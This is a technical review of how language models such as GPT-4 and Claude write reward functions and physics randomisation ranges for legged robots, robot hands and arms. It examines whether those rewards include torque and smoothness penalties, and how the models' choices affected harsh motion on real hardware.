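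Other work on walking robots also suggests that posture and smoothness terms are useful together. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) replaces the usual 20 or more hand-written terms with a compact set that includes speed tracking, a penalty on the action rate and a penalty for straying from a default pose. Policies trained on this set ran on real humanoids. In experiments Claude ran for Khandelwal and Gupta, a stronger height penalty improved speed tracking, which suggests that a search may keep a posture term even when its score measures only speed.

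### Torque and energy

Neither of DrEureka's final Go1 rewards has a term for torque or energy. Ma and colleagues did not ask for one in the walking prompt, and in the yoga-ball prompt they only said what weight to use if GPT-4 included a torque term.

The suggested weight would have done very little. In the earlier example of twelve joints at 10 newton-metres each, a weight of 0.00001 subtracts 0.012, about 0.3% of the yoga-ball reward. In the human-written walking reward, the penalty is 12% of the speed reward. The suggested weight would have to be about 35 times larger to match that share.

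The yoga-ball reward's penalty on large actions partly discourages high torque, because a large raw output sets a joint's target far from the default pose, which usually produces high torque. If this policy's output is scaled like the walking policy's, holding a knee's target one radian from the default pose reduces the reward by about 3%.

The walking reward has no such term, so it does nothing about the stuck leg from the earlier example. Its height factor gives some indirect protection, because keeping the torso at 34 centimetres limits how deeply the robot can crouch. A heavy load on the robot's back would still heat the motors, and the reward would not discourage that heating.

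Asking for a behavior in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the reward will include a term for it. GPT-4's final reward for the LEAP hand has no smoothness term, although the prompt asked for a smooth and steady policy.

### Rewards from newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may include protective terms without being told. Checking this requires both a published reward and its prompt, because some prompts suggest such terms. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE*, used GPT-4o mini to write rewards for a sprinting humanoid and credited the results partly to terms for energy efficiency. But they told the model to penalize unnecessary energy use and gave it an answer template with a slot named "energy_efficiency". Their prompt also specifies the joint angles of Usain Bolt's stride. The energy terms are therefore weak evidence of what the model would have written by itself.

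Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the reward and the code that selects what the policy can observe. In their prompts, they asked for a useful learning signal and warned against misleading proxies, but didn't mention smoothness, torque or real hardware. One task was to keep a simulated Go1 standing near one spot while random shoves of 150 to 400 newtons hit it from the side. The search ranked candidates by how often the robot lasted the episode with an average drift below 10 centimetres.

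The best reward for this task has 14 terms, including penalties for abrupt actions, torque and angular velocity. Jaswal and colleagues list motor torques among the quantities available to the model, which may have prompted the torque term, but nobody asked for that term. They report that smoothness penalties appeared repeatedly in their continuous-control tasks. They describe the resulting behaviour as smooth and energy-efficient, though they measured only success rates.

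The effect of such penalties depends on their weights. Jaswal and colleagues don't give these for the Go1, but they do for a simulated Panda arm that had to follow a moving target. There, a change in command of norm 1 reduces the reward by 0.002, which is 0.2% of the maximum tracking reward, compared with 10% in DrEureka's walking reward. The comparison is rough because the two robots' commands have different units, but almost any gain in tracking accuracy would outweigh a penalty as small as the Panda's.

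In *Hyperagents* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's code and prompts and favours the versions that score well. One of the agent's jobs was to write a reward that makes a simulated Go2 walk at a target speed, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet doing both the rewriting and the reward design. The only instruction for the rewriting was to modify any part of the code, and the score measured only the error in walking speed. The best agent nevertheless came to include its own written guidelines for rewards, which recommend these penalties:

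- 0.01 × the squared change in the policy's output
- 0.001 × the squared change in joint speeds
- 0.0005 × the squared joint speeds
- further penalties for tilt, sideways movement and straying from a body height of 0.32 metres.

When the main speed term is near 1, the penalty is about 1% of that term for a change of norm 1 and about 25% for a change of norm 5. The human-written Go1 reward has the same proportions. Claude also received a default reward with the task, so it may have copied the terms from there or recalled them from public training code. Either way, the guidelines follow human convention and leave the same gaps for stationary loads and hard landings.

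The guidelines also suggest that Claude tried to penalise torque. This simulator gives the reward function no torque values, and an early version of the guidelines notes that rewards must not use them. A later version makes this a rule marked critical and also bans code that checks whether torques exist before using them. The agent would hardly have needed that ban unless it kept writing rewards that crashed because they used torque. A simulator that leaves out torque can therefore keep a torque penalty out of the reward even when the model would otherwise write one.

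Some other recent rewards have no such terms. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints, as examples of failure, two rewards that Claude wrote for a simulated four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Both penalise sideways or vertical movement, jumping or hopping, a low body and early falls, but neither has a torque, energy or action-rate term to protect the motors. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for the humanoids that flailed in the benchmark study described earlier, so a newer model doesn't guarantee a gentle gait.

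These two rewards failed from too much caution. The humanoid's reward is

r = 3.5 × tanh(forward speed) × upright × heading + upright + 0.8 × heading + 0.5 × height − penalties

where upright, heading and height measure how well the robot holds its posture and direction. The penalties include 8 for a fall that ends the episode early. If each measure peaks at 1, a robot that stands still in perfect posture earns 2.3 of a possible 5.8, or 40%, with no risk of a fall. *LLMs as MDP Designers* argues that such a design can weaken the signal the robot needs to discover walking.

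DrEureka's walking reward also multiplies speed by posture, and its robot learned to run. One likely reason is that standing still earned only 14% of the maximum, and the reward had no large penalties. A quadruped is also harder to knock over than a humanoid. In Jaswal and colleagues' shoving task, an early version of the reward function rewarded the Go1 for returning to its spot only while it was upright. A later version from the same search dropped that condition and changed other parts of the reward and the observations, and success rose from 32% to 55%.

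## Machine-written physics ranges as a second source of harsh motion

The safety instruction in DrEureka applied only to the reward, but GPT-4 also chose the domain randomisation ranges, which set how much properties such as friction and motor strength varied in training. When it chose poor ranges, policies trained on the same walking reward moved violently on the real robot.

Domain randomisation assumes, as Ha and colleagues explain, that a policy that copes with sufficiently varied simulations will probably also work in the real world. Choosing how much to vary the simulations is hard. According to the review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), narrow ranges may miss the real robot's physics, while very broad ones can make a policy overly cautious or unstable. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation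 Injection* (2025) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid and found forward-speed errors of 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones.

### How GPT-4 chose the ranges

Ma and colleagues first measured, in five steps, which physical conditions the robot could tolerate, to give GPT-4 a rough scale for its physics ranges. They call the result the reward-aware physics prior because it depends on the behaviour the robot learned from the reward.

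1. Train a first policy on the finished reward, with all the physics at the simulator's default values.
2. Set one parameter, such as friction, to each of a series of test values and leave the others alone.
3. Run the first policy at each value, without retraining it, and check whether it still succeeds. For walking, success depends only on forward speed.
4. Keep the lowest and highest values at which it succeeded.
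5. Repeat this for the other parameters. The Go1 had 13 in all.

GPT-4 then received these bounds and chose which parameters to vary and over what ranges. The prompt included a reminder that the ranges need not fill the bounds and that more variation makes learning harder. GPT-4 wrote 16 independent answers, and PPO trained new policies on each with the reward unchanged.

| Parameter | Values tested | Bounds from the first policy | One of GPT-4's choices |
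|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Added joint inertia (kg·m²) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |

The procedure did not narrow the friction range, because the first policy succeeded at every test value, even zero. The robot may have been able to run at zero friction because the physics engine behind Isaac Gym by default averages the friction of the two surfaces in contact, so a foot set to 0 on a floor set to 1 still has an effective friction of 0.5. GPT-4 narrowed the range itself, commenting that 0.5 to 5 would cover surfaces like tiles, grass and dirt. The procedure mattered much more for the centre of mass, where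 the test values went as far as ten metres outside the robot.

The bounds have two weaknesses. The first policy could tremble at some friction value and still pass, since only speed counted. Because each parameter varied alone, nobody checked combinations. A 12-kilogram robot carrying 5 extra kilograms on half-strength motors must command about 2.8 times the usual torque to hold itself up, although each change is within bounds. With GPT-4's ranges in the table, the worst case is about 1.6 times the usual torque.

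### Results on the Go1

Ma and colleagues ran track tests on the real Go1. Every row below except the first uses GPT-4's reward, and those rows differ only in their training physics.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward, human-chosen ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| No randomisation | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
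| The full bounds | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
| Random ranges inside the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4's ranges inside the bounds, average | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| GPT-4's ranges inside the bounds, best | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4's ranges, given only parameter names | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
| GPT-4's ranges, given only the test values | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 1.13 |

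*Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022) set the human-chosen ranges, varying friction from 0.05 to 4, motor strength by 10% either way and payload from −1 to 3 kilograms. Most of GPT-4's speed gain over the human design came from its physics ranges, which added 0.31 metres per second on top of the 0.03 from its reward alone. GPT-4's best policy also matched or beat the human design in tests on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

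In each of the last two rows' experiments, mentioned earlier, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously and scored zero, so each row's averages come from one working policy. Multiplying the averages by 16 shows that the working policy in the first experiment ran the full track at about 1.4 metres per second, and the one in the second covered about 4.5 metres at 1.3 metres per second. Ma and colleagues don't say how many of the other 30 policies tripped the fault and how many they counted as failures for other reasons.

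In both failing experiments, as in the successful one, GPT-4 was told that the robot should run "while remaining steady and safe in the real world". This wording didn't help it find safe physics ranges.

The failure also occurs without a language model. The team tried the cross-entropy method, a standard numerical search that tests policies on the real robot and moves the ranges towards those that worked. All its policies scored zero when it started with a spread of 1 for every parameter, but it reached 1.46 metres per second when it started inside the bounds.

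### Why wide ranges teach a robot to push too hard

Training on the full bounds is safer than training with no bounds, but Ma and colleagues measured higher hip torques on the real Go1 with policies trained on the full bounds than with those trained on GPT-4's narrower ranges. The full-bounds policies were also slower, averaging 1.43 metres per second against 1.66. The researchers attribute the higher torques to the wide ranges, especially for friction, which force the robot to over-exert itself.

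The paper doesn't explain why training across a wide range of friction would produce harsh motion, but simple mechanics suggests a reason. On a slippery floor, a foot can push the body forward only if it also presses down hard. Pushing forward with 40 newtons takes at least 80 newtons of downward force when the friction coefficient is 0.5. On a very sticky floor, a foot that scuffs the ground is hard to drag free. A foot that carries a quarter of a 12-kilogram robot's weight resists sliding with up to 29 newtons when the coefficient is 1, and with about 150 when it is 5. If the foot is 0.3 metres below the hip, dragging it free takes about 9 newton-metres at the hip when the coefficient is 1 and 44 when it is 5. The motors of the MIT Mini Cheetah, a robot of similar size, can produce at most 17 newton-metres. A policy that trains on both kinds of floor therefore benefits from stamping and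 lifting its feet sharply, and it may keep doing so on an ordinary lab floor.

Margolis and colleagues note that plain domain randomisation makes behaviour conservative because the policy has no way to run differently on ice and on grass. To let the policy adapt, they train a teacher that receives the true friction and mass, then a student that imitates the teacher using only the last 15 steps (0.3 seconds) of sensor readings. DrEureka's walking policies were also trained with a teacher and a student, so they could probably adapt a little, but the full bounds still led to higher torques.

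Friction may not be the main cause. The full bounds also include motors at half strength, and a policy that has learned to command extra torque from weak motors gets too much from normal ones. Ma and colleagues never widened one range at a time, so their measurements can't separate the effects of friction and motor strength.

GPT-4's friction range was wide by the standards of walking-robot training. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) uses 0.4 to 1.0 and treats the upper end as ground with very high friction, like asphalt. For the same Go1, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used 0.4 to 1.1. If the simulator samples evenly between 0.5 and 5, 89% of the simulated floors have more friction than asphalt by that measure, almost the same share as between 0 and 10. The narrower range mainly removes the extremes. Some excess may be justified. *CTBC* (2025), a study of a wheeled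 two-legged robot, uses 0.2 to 1.6 partly to make up for the simulator's simplified contact physics.

Most earlier work reports that wide ranges cause a different problem, slow movement. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found that randomisation lowered the top trotting speed of a Laikago quadruped from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, in simulation and on the robot. Both problems can occur together, because a robot can plant its feet hard and still run slowly.

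The same study recommends varying only the parameters that matter. Delay was one of them. Policies trained without randomisation failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while a policy trained with varying delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked at 32 milliseconds. GPT-4's list of 13 parameters for the Go1 omitted delay, although late commands are a likely cause of chattering joints.

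### Smooth in simulation, jerky on the robot

The 30 dangerous policies trained on a reward that penalises rough commands. There are two plausible reasons why this didn't protect the robot.

The simulation learning curves for these two experiments show that GPT-4's physics ranges made the policies hard to train, so training may have failed. Because GPT-4's reward multiplies its factors together, a robot that can barely stay upright gains little from smoother commands.

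Alternatively, the policy may have learned motions that are smooth only on the simulated robot. The smoothness factor measures commands in the simulator, where they depend on how the simulated leg responds. Suppose the simulator adds 1 kg·m² to a joint's inertia, which the uninformative test values allow. With the leg inertia of 0.05 kg·m² assumed earlier, a torque of 6 newton-metres for one 20-millisecond step changes the simulated joint's speed by 0.11 radians per second, but the real joint's by 2.4. A correction that was gentle in training is then far too strong on the robot, and the policy's next command has to undo it. A smoothness term can't prevent this, because the jerkiness appears only on hardware.

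Ma and colleagues don't report the ranges that GPT-4 chose in these experiments, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. At least one of the failures is unlikely to be due to friction, though, because GPT-4 received the same friction limits, 0 to 10, in the experiment with uninformative test values as in the successful one. The limits for mass, motors, joints, pushes and gravity differed.

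The reward code alone doesn't determine whether a policy is safe. The same five reward factors led to a robot that ran the whole track at 1.83 metres per second and to robots that cut their own power. An engineer checking the reward for smoothness and posture terms would have approved it in every case.

Physics settings that people choose can cause harsh motion too. *HuMBLE* found that its policy held the ankles of a real Unitree G1 humanoid too stiffly, and added random bumps to the simulated ground to correct this. The bumps appear only after the midpoint of the teacher's training, so that the robot first learns the style of human movement on flat ground.

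### Choosing a policy before it runs

The speeds in the table come from one robot on a short track, and some of the gaps are small relative to the noise. The team trained only three policies for each fixed set of ranges, so the full bounds' average of 1.43 metres per second has a standard error of about 0.26, which is larger than the 0.23 gap between it and GPT-4's 1.66. If the human design's average also comes from three runs, the gap of 0.34 between it and GPT-4's average is about 1.3 standard errors. The failure of 30 out of 32 policies is a much larger effect, and this noise hardly affects it. The torque comparison covers only the hips, and higher readings are not evidence of damage.

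The best policy's 1.83 also overstates what a user could expect, because the team identified it by running all 16 on the robot. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they found no good way to choose a policy in simulation. Each policy trains under its own physics, so the scores aren't comparable. Testing every policy under the same physics would make them comparable, but might not identify the best one. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomisation scored about the same in simulation.

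Another limitation they name is that the ranges stay fixed once GPT-4 has written them. Later work has started to let them change. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts policies for legged robots in learned dynamics instead of relying on a fixed range. In *AURA* (Zhu, Tanaka and Hong, 2025), GPT-4.1 writes the reward and the randomisation together for each stage of training, then revises both for the next stage based on the results. The system also retrieves settings from earlier runs, which give the model a guide to scale without the need for a first policy. One friction range it wrote was 0.6 to 1.1, close to what people choose. A 0.6-metre humanoid running the policies walked outdoors and over a 50-millimetre step, but these hardware tests were qualitative. Software checks each file for malformed settings before training starts, but it doesn't detect incorrect physics.

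## Hands and arms

DrEureka's other robot, the LEAP hand, can be damaged in different ways than a walking robot. A hand, or an arm on a fixed base, spends much of its working time pressing on something, so a bad motion can ruin the object as well as the motors. It can't fall over, and it seldom takes the hard landings that break a leg's gears.

Contact is especially hard to control. A fingertip a millimetre out of place either misses the object or pushes into it, so a small position error causes a large change in force. A policy that corrects every such error with a large command makes the gripper tremble around the object. A fast-moving finger can also knock the object out of the hand.

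Squeezing too hard is less visible. The cube in the LEAP hand tests weighs 46 grams, or about 0.45 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, two fingertips can hold it by pressing with 0.45 newtons each. Pressing ten times as hard holds it more securely. Nothing cracks or dents in training, because simulators usually treat objects as rigid. A reward for keeping hold of the object therefore tends to favour a tight grip.

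Finger motors are also small, with little metal to absorb heat, and they must produce torque for as long as a grip lasts. In a steady squeeze, as with a stuck leg, the torque penalty is the only penalty that grows with the force.

### Turning a cube in the palm

Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a reward that makes the LEAP hand turn a cube about its vertical axis as many times as possible. For safety, they asked that the cube stay in the palm with almost no sideways speed, that the policy be smooth and steady because it would run on a real robot, and that the reward penalise fingers for moving far from their starting position. They gave a target speed of about 0.25 radians per second and said that faster was acceptable.

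The task score counts each step's rotation speed only up to the target of 0.25 radians per second, partly because the simulator sometimes gives extreme readings of the cube's speed. Without this cap, one false reading of 50 radians per second would add as much to the score as 200 steps at the target speed.

This cap also makes the ranking less favourable to violent policies than the one for the Go1, because spinning the cube faster than 0.25 radians per second adds nothing to a policy's score. As on the yoga ball, though, trembling by itself doesn't lower the score.

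| Term | Human-written reward | GPT-4's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the cube | 1.25 × speed, counted up to 0.25 rad/s | speed up to 0.25 rad/s, then rising slowly towards 1.25 |
| Cube sliding or bouncing | −0.3 × speed | −3 × speed |
| Fingers away from their start | −0.1 × ‖q − q₀‖ | −0.2 × ‖q − q₀‖ |
| Cube falls | −10 | −5 |
| Torque | −0.1 × Σ τᵢ² | none |
| Work done by the motors | −1 × work | none |
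| Change of command | none | none |

q is the list of finger joint angles and q₀ is its starting value. Above the target speed, GPT-4's turning term is 0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − speed), which gives 0.47 at 0.5 radians per second and 0.78 at 1. Even with a false speed reading, the term can be at most five times its value at the target speed. Ma and colleagues write that they don't explicitly reward turning faster than the target, which is true of the task score but not of this reward.

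GPT-4 was asked for steadiness and wrote a reward that penalizes movement of the cube more than movement of the fingers. If the cube slides at 5 centimetres per second, the robot loses 60% of the reward for turning at the target speed, compared with 5% under the human-written reward. If a joint flips between 0.1 radians on either side of its starting angle, the robot loses 8%, the same as if the joint rests 0.1 radians away. Smaller trembling barely reduces the reward unless it shakes the cube.

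The human-written reward doesn't penalise changes of command either, but it does penalise torque. If all sixteen joints exert 0.1 newton-metres, the penalty cancels 5% of the maximum turning reward, and at 0.44 newton-metres it cancels all of it. GPT-4's reward has no such penalty, so squeezing the cube as hard as possible earns the same reward as holding it lightly.

On the real hand, Ma and colleagues measured how far each policy turned the cube in 20 seconds and how long it kept the cube from falling.

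| Design | Rotation (radians) | Time before a fall (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward and physics ranges | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, best policy | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of all policies | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |

The best policy turned the cube one and a half times, almost three times as far as the human design. As with the Go1, the team found the best policy by trying every policy on the robot, so the average is a fairer guide. On average, the policies turned the cube 1.43 radians farther than the human design, a difference of less than one standard deviation of either result, and some of them dropped the cube.

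Ma and colleagues reported torque only for the Go1's hips, so the faster turning may or may not have worked the finger motors harder. The human design averaged 0.16 radians per second, well below its target. Its torque and work penalties may have slowed the turning, but its physics ranges may equally be the cause, since the team changed both together. They ran no hand experiment without the safety instruction, so the effect of the words "smooth and steady" on this task is unknown.

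A note in the prompt for the physics ranges may have provided part of the protection against squeezing. The prompt allowed cube masses from 10 grams to 1 kilogram, but the note gave the real cube's weight as 46 grams, and GPT-4 chose a range of 40 to 50 grams. If it had used the whole allowed range, the policy would have had to learn a grip that could hold a cube 22 times as heavy as the real one. The tolerance test that narrowed several of the Go1's ranges didn't help here, because the bounds for mass were the same as the values tested.

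### A hand with touch sensors

In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried rewards written by a language model on a harder version of this task. Their Allegro Hand has four fingers with soft, camera-based touch sensors in the tips. It had to hold an object clear of the palm and rotate it about three axes, with the palm facing up or down.

The researchers ran a Eureka-style search with each of five language models. Each search had five rounds of four rewards, and the score was the number of small rotation targets the hand reached in a row. Their task description covered regrasping and repositioning the object but not smoothness, safety or hardware. After the search, they trained a policy on the best reward for 8 billion steps, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only joint and touch readings. The second policy ran on the real hand without further tuning.

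The human-written reward for this task penalises torque, measured by the size of the torque vector, and work, measured by the absolute value of torque times joint speed. It also adds penalties when the fingers leave their starting pose or the object moves too fast. A curriculum keeps these penalties at zero until the hand has learned to rotate the object, much as in the two-stage training described earlier.

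The best reward from each of the five models contains none of these effort terms. All five combine closeness to the target pose, good fingertip contact and a bonus for reaching a target. Field and colleagues present the brevity of these rewards as a strength, at 24 to 43 lines of code against 111 for the human version, but some of the missing lines are the ones that limit effort.

The models could hardly have written a torque or action-rate penalty, because the list of more than 70 variables that Field and colleagues gave them includes neither torques nor commands. The list does include joint speeds and the contact force at each fingertip, so any model could have penalised hard squeezing, but none of the five best rewards does. The human-written reward doesn't directly penalise it either, because its term for fingertip force penalises only a grip weaker than twice the object's weight.

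The models could also scale a penalty that the environment applies when the hand loses the object or tilts it too far. GPT-4o and o3-mini left it at full strength. Gemini 1.5 Flash cut it to a thousandth of that in its best reward, and Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 left it out. The policies still had some reason to hold on to the object, because a drop ends the episode and forfeits all later reward.

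One exchange with DeepSeek-R1 shows how a reward search can weaken a protective term. The model had written a term that favours slow movement of the object. When it revised the reward, it cut the term's weight from 0.8 to 0.5, explaining that this would stop velocity penalties from dominating. In the next training log, the term had the same value, 0.49 in magnitude, at every checkpoint. The feedback prompt offers discarding a term as an option when its value stays constant like this.

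The log was also misleading because the code added the term to the total reward but recorded it with a minus sign, which made a near-perfect score look like a constant loss. DeepSeek-R1's best reward has no velocity term. The search may have dropped it, but Field and colleagues don't say whether this reward came from the same search.

| Reward written by | Rotations, simulation | Seconds held, simulation | Rotations, real hand | Seconds held, real hand |
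|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.92 | 27.2 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 24.4 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 24.1 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 22.9 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

In simulation, policies trained with the machine-written rewards rotated the object faster but lost it sooner. These results come from the first policy, which also knows the object's exact position, in episodes of at most 30 seconds. On the real hand, with ten household objects, the machine-written rewards led to faster rotation and a longer hold. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies had become very sensitive to small changes in contact. This sensitivity caused failures in simulation, where contact is abrupt, but the softer signals from the real sensors let the hand detect a slip early and regrasp.

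The advantage varies with the direction of rotation. With the palm up and the object turning about the y-axis, the human reward did slightly better than all three others. Much of DeepSeek-R1's lead comes from rotation about the same axis with the palm down, where it reached 1.78 rotations against 0.67. Without that case, its lead falls from 38% to 21%.

These results are good evidence that a hand policy can transfer without a torque or smoothness term in its reward. Field and colleagues changed only the reward and kept the rest of the earlier human-designed pipeline, including the curriculum and the imitation step. Their 30-second trials were too short to reveal an overheating motor. They reported rotations and holding time, but not torque, temperature or grip force. They could probably have estimated grip force from their fingertip sensors, which register contact.

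### Adding penalties to a simulated arm

Two students at Stanford University measured rough motion directly in a course project, though only in simulation and with stand-ins for force. They used the Fetch arm, a standard simulated robot whose commands move the gripper and open or close its fingers. The arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a target in one task, and slide an object to a target in the other. The students trained the policies for up to 500,000 steps with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, and tested each policy on 100 episodes.

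GPT-4o wrote one set of rewards in a single attempt. For picking, the reward is 1 when the object is within 5 centimetres of the target and otherwise minus the distance. For sliding, it is

r = −distance − 0.01 × ‖a‖

where a is the command. Nobody had told GPT-4o to penalise large commands, but the penalty is tiny. Each of the command's four numbers lies between −1 and 1, so the largest possible command loses as much reward as an extra 2 centimetres of distance. The students also ran a Eureka-style search with GPT-4o.

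They then tried three remedies of their own:

- **Physics penalties** subtract c × Σ max(0, value − threshold)² from the reward. The values include the size of the command, the change of command, the object's speed and acceleration, drops and slams into the table.
- **A reference policy** comes from training on a plain success signal. The new policy then loses reward for acting differently from it, with a weight β.
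- **A reward ensemble** uses the lowest of three machine-written rewards at each step, so that a flaw in one can't earn much.

The students counted an action violation whenever the size of the command, ‖aₜ‖, passed a threshold, and a jerk violation whenever the change in the command from one step to the next, ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖, passed another. Their "jerk" is therefore the action rate. They don't report the thresholds, so the percentages can't be compared with those of other studies.

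| Training set-up | Pick: success | Pick: action violations | Pick: jerk violations | Slide: success | Slide: action violations | Slide: jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37% | 34.1% | 31.8% | 14% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Eureka-style search | 52% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 64% | 11.9% | 14.3% |
| Physics penalties, c = 1 | 3% | 59.2% | 0.1% | 62% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.01 | 93% | 23.3% | 57.5% | 58% | 2.2% | 9.9% |
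| Ensemble | 4% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 52% | 7.1% | 9.5% |

On the sliding task, the physics penalties reduced jerk violations by two-thirds and action violations by three-quarters, while success stayed about the same. With 100 test episodes, the difference between 62% and 64% success is well within chance.

With the same penalties, the arm almost never succeeded at picking. The students suggest that grasping needs repeated contact and corrective movements, which the penalties discourage. The arm almost never changed its command abruptly, but its commands were too large in 59.2% of steps, nearly four times as often as without the penalties. An arm that pushes steadily in one direction would produce this pattern. The shape of the penalty may also have contributed to the high violation rate, because a command that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 reduces the reward by only 0.01 but still counts as a full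 violation.

The ensemble had no jerk violations on picking, but it succeeded only 4% of the time. An arm that hardly attempts the task can look very safe, so comparing violation rates is informative only between policies with similar success rates.

The reference policy had the opposite effect on picking. It raised success from 52% to 93% and jerk violations from 24.4% to 57.5%. In the videos, the students saw larger and faster corrections near the object. A search that ranked these policies by success would have chosen this one, the roughest in the study by the jerk measure. On sliding, the same method made the motion calmer but lowered success by a few points.

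The search without added penalties didn't reliably make motion smoother either. On picking, both kinds of violation fell compared with the single attempt. On sliding, jerk violations rose from 8.8% to 14.3% as success rose from 14% to 64%. Even successful policies from the search sometimes oscillated near the object, especially while grasping it or setting it down.

The students also varied the strength of their penalties.

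| Setting | Pick: success | Slide: success |
|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 52% | 64% |
| Physics penalties, c = 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| Physics penalties, c = 1 | 3% | 62% |
| Physics penalties, c = 10 | 3% | 0% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.01 | 93% | 58% |
| Reference policy, β = 0.1 | 17% | 6% |
| Reference policy, β = 1 | 4% | 0% |

Every physics penalty hurt picking, even the weakest. Sliding still worked with a penalty ten times as strong as the weakest, but failed completely at a hundred times. The useful range was even narrower for the reference policy, where raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 ruined both tasks.

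Success on sliding was lower with the weak physics penalty than with the medium one, which is hard to explain except as random variation between training runs. The results appear to come from one run per setting, so differences of 10 or 15 points may not mean much. The drop from 52% to 3% is too large to dismiss as random variation.

Neither measure is a force, so a gripper can crush an object with a small, constant command without either kind of violation, and a large command in free space may put little load on the arm. The students also collected data on drops and table slams but left this data out of their results.

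### Real arms

Rewards written by language models had been used on real robot arms by 2023. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a fixed menu of reward terms, so any limit on effort was largely up to the people who wrote the menu. When a language model writes free-form reward code, that choice is left to the model.

In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (Turcato, Iovino and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote rewards for the ABB YuMi, a two-armed robot for working alongside people. It wrote each reward in one attempt, with no search, along with the code that decides whether the robot has succeeded or failed. The ten tasks included pushing and stacking cubes, lifting a vial out of a rack and inserting a pen into a roll of tape.

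Their prompt gave GPT-4 general tips on rewards, including one to keep penalties for unwanted actions very small compared with the positive rewards. The rewards for the first seven tasks consist of distances, heights, finger contacts and penalties for moving the wrong object. They have no term for torque, smoothness or contact force.

GPT-4 had access to the contact force, but in four of those seven rewards its code reads the total force between the fingers and the object and never uses it. GPT-4 probably copied this from the example reward in the prompt. Each finger that touches the object earns 1 point, however hard it presses. Two weights in the cube-stacking reward carry the comment "manual", which suggests that a person adjusted them afterwards.

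People also protected the objects by defining failure in exact distances in the task descriptions, which GPT-4 turned into code. The vial task, for example, fails if the vial moves more than 2.5 centimetres sideways, and the cube-picking task fails if the robot shifts the neighbouring cube by 5 millimetres. These rules discourage knocking things over, but they don't cover a vial that cracks without moving.

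Turcato and colleagues also added a fixed formula for the reward on success, so that the robot finishes the task instead of lingering to collect small bonuses:

success reward = 10 × T × max(sum of bonuses, 1)

where T is the maximum number of steps, 1,000. In the vial task, the bonuses at the moment of success add up to about 12.1, so success is worth about 121,000.

Such a large reward strongly favors speed. Training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the policy makes 100 decisions per second if it acts at every simulator step. At the start of an episode, success after one second is then worth about 44,000, and success after two seconds about 16,000. A penalty as large as all the bonuses together, applied at every step of the episode, would subtract at most about 1,200. Even if GPT-4 had written a torque penalty that large, the penalty would have made little difference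 to a policy that could finish sooner by moving harder.

In simulation, the policies learned all ten tasks, most with high success rates. On the real YuMi, a joint position controller followed trajectories from the simulated policies, and the gripper used both force and position control. Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some of the tasks this way but gave no success rates, torques or grip forces for the real robot. The clearest safeguard against crushing an object was the gripper's force control, which people had supplied.

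## Does a fix carry over to another task, simulator or robot?

The instruction that kept the Go1 on its feet specified a torso height suited to that robot, and the YuMi's best safeguard was force control built into its gripper. Someone starting with a new robot or task needs to know which parts of these fixes they can reuse. Ma and colleagues wrote a separate safety instruction for each of DrEureka's three tasks, and comparing them gives a first answer.

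### Three instructions side by side

| | Go1, running | LEAP hand, turning a cube | Go1, balancing on a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | a real robot will run the policy | the same | the same |
| Smoothness | minimal action rate, smooth legs | smooth and steady | no jittery or fast actions |
| Posture | torso level, near 0.34 m | fingers near their starting position | body no lower than the top of the ball |
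| Speed | 2 m/s | about 0.25 rad/s | none given |
| Size of penalties | none given | none given | small, and near 0.00001 for torque |
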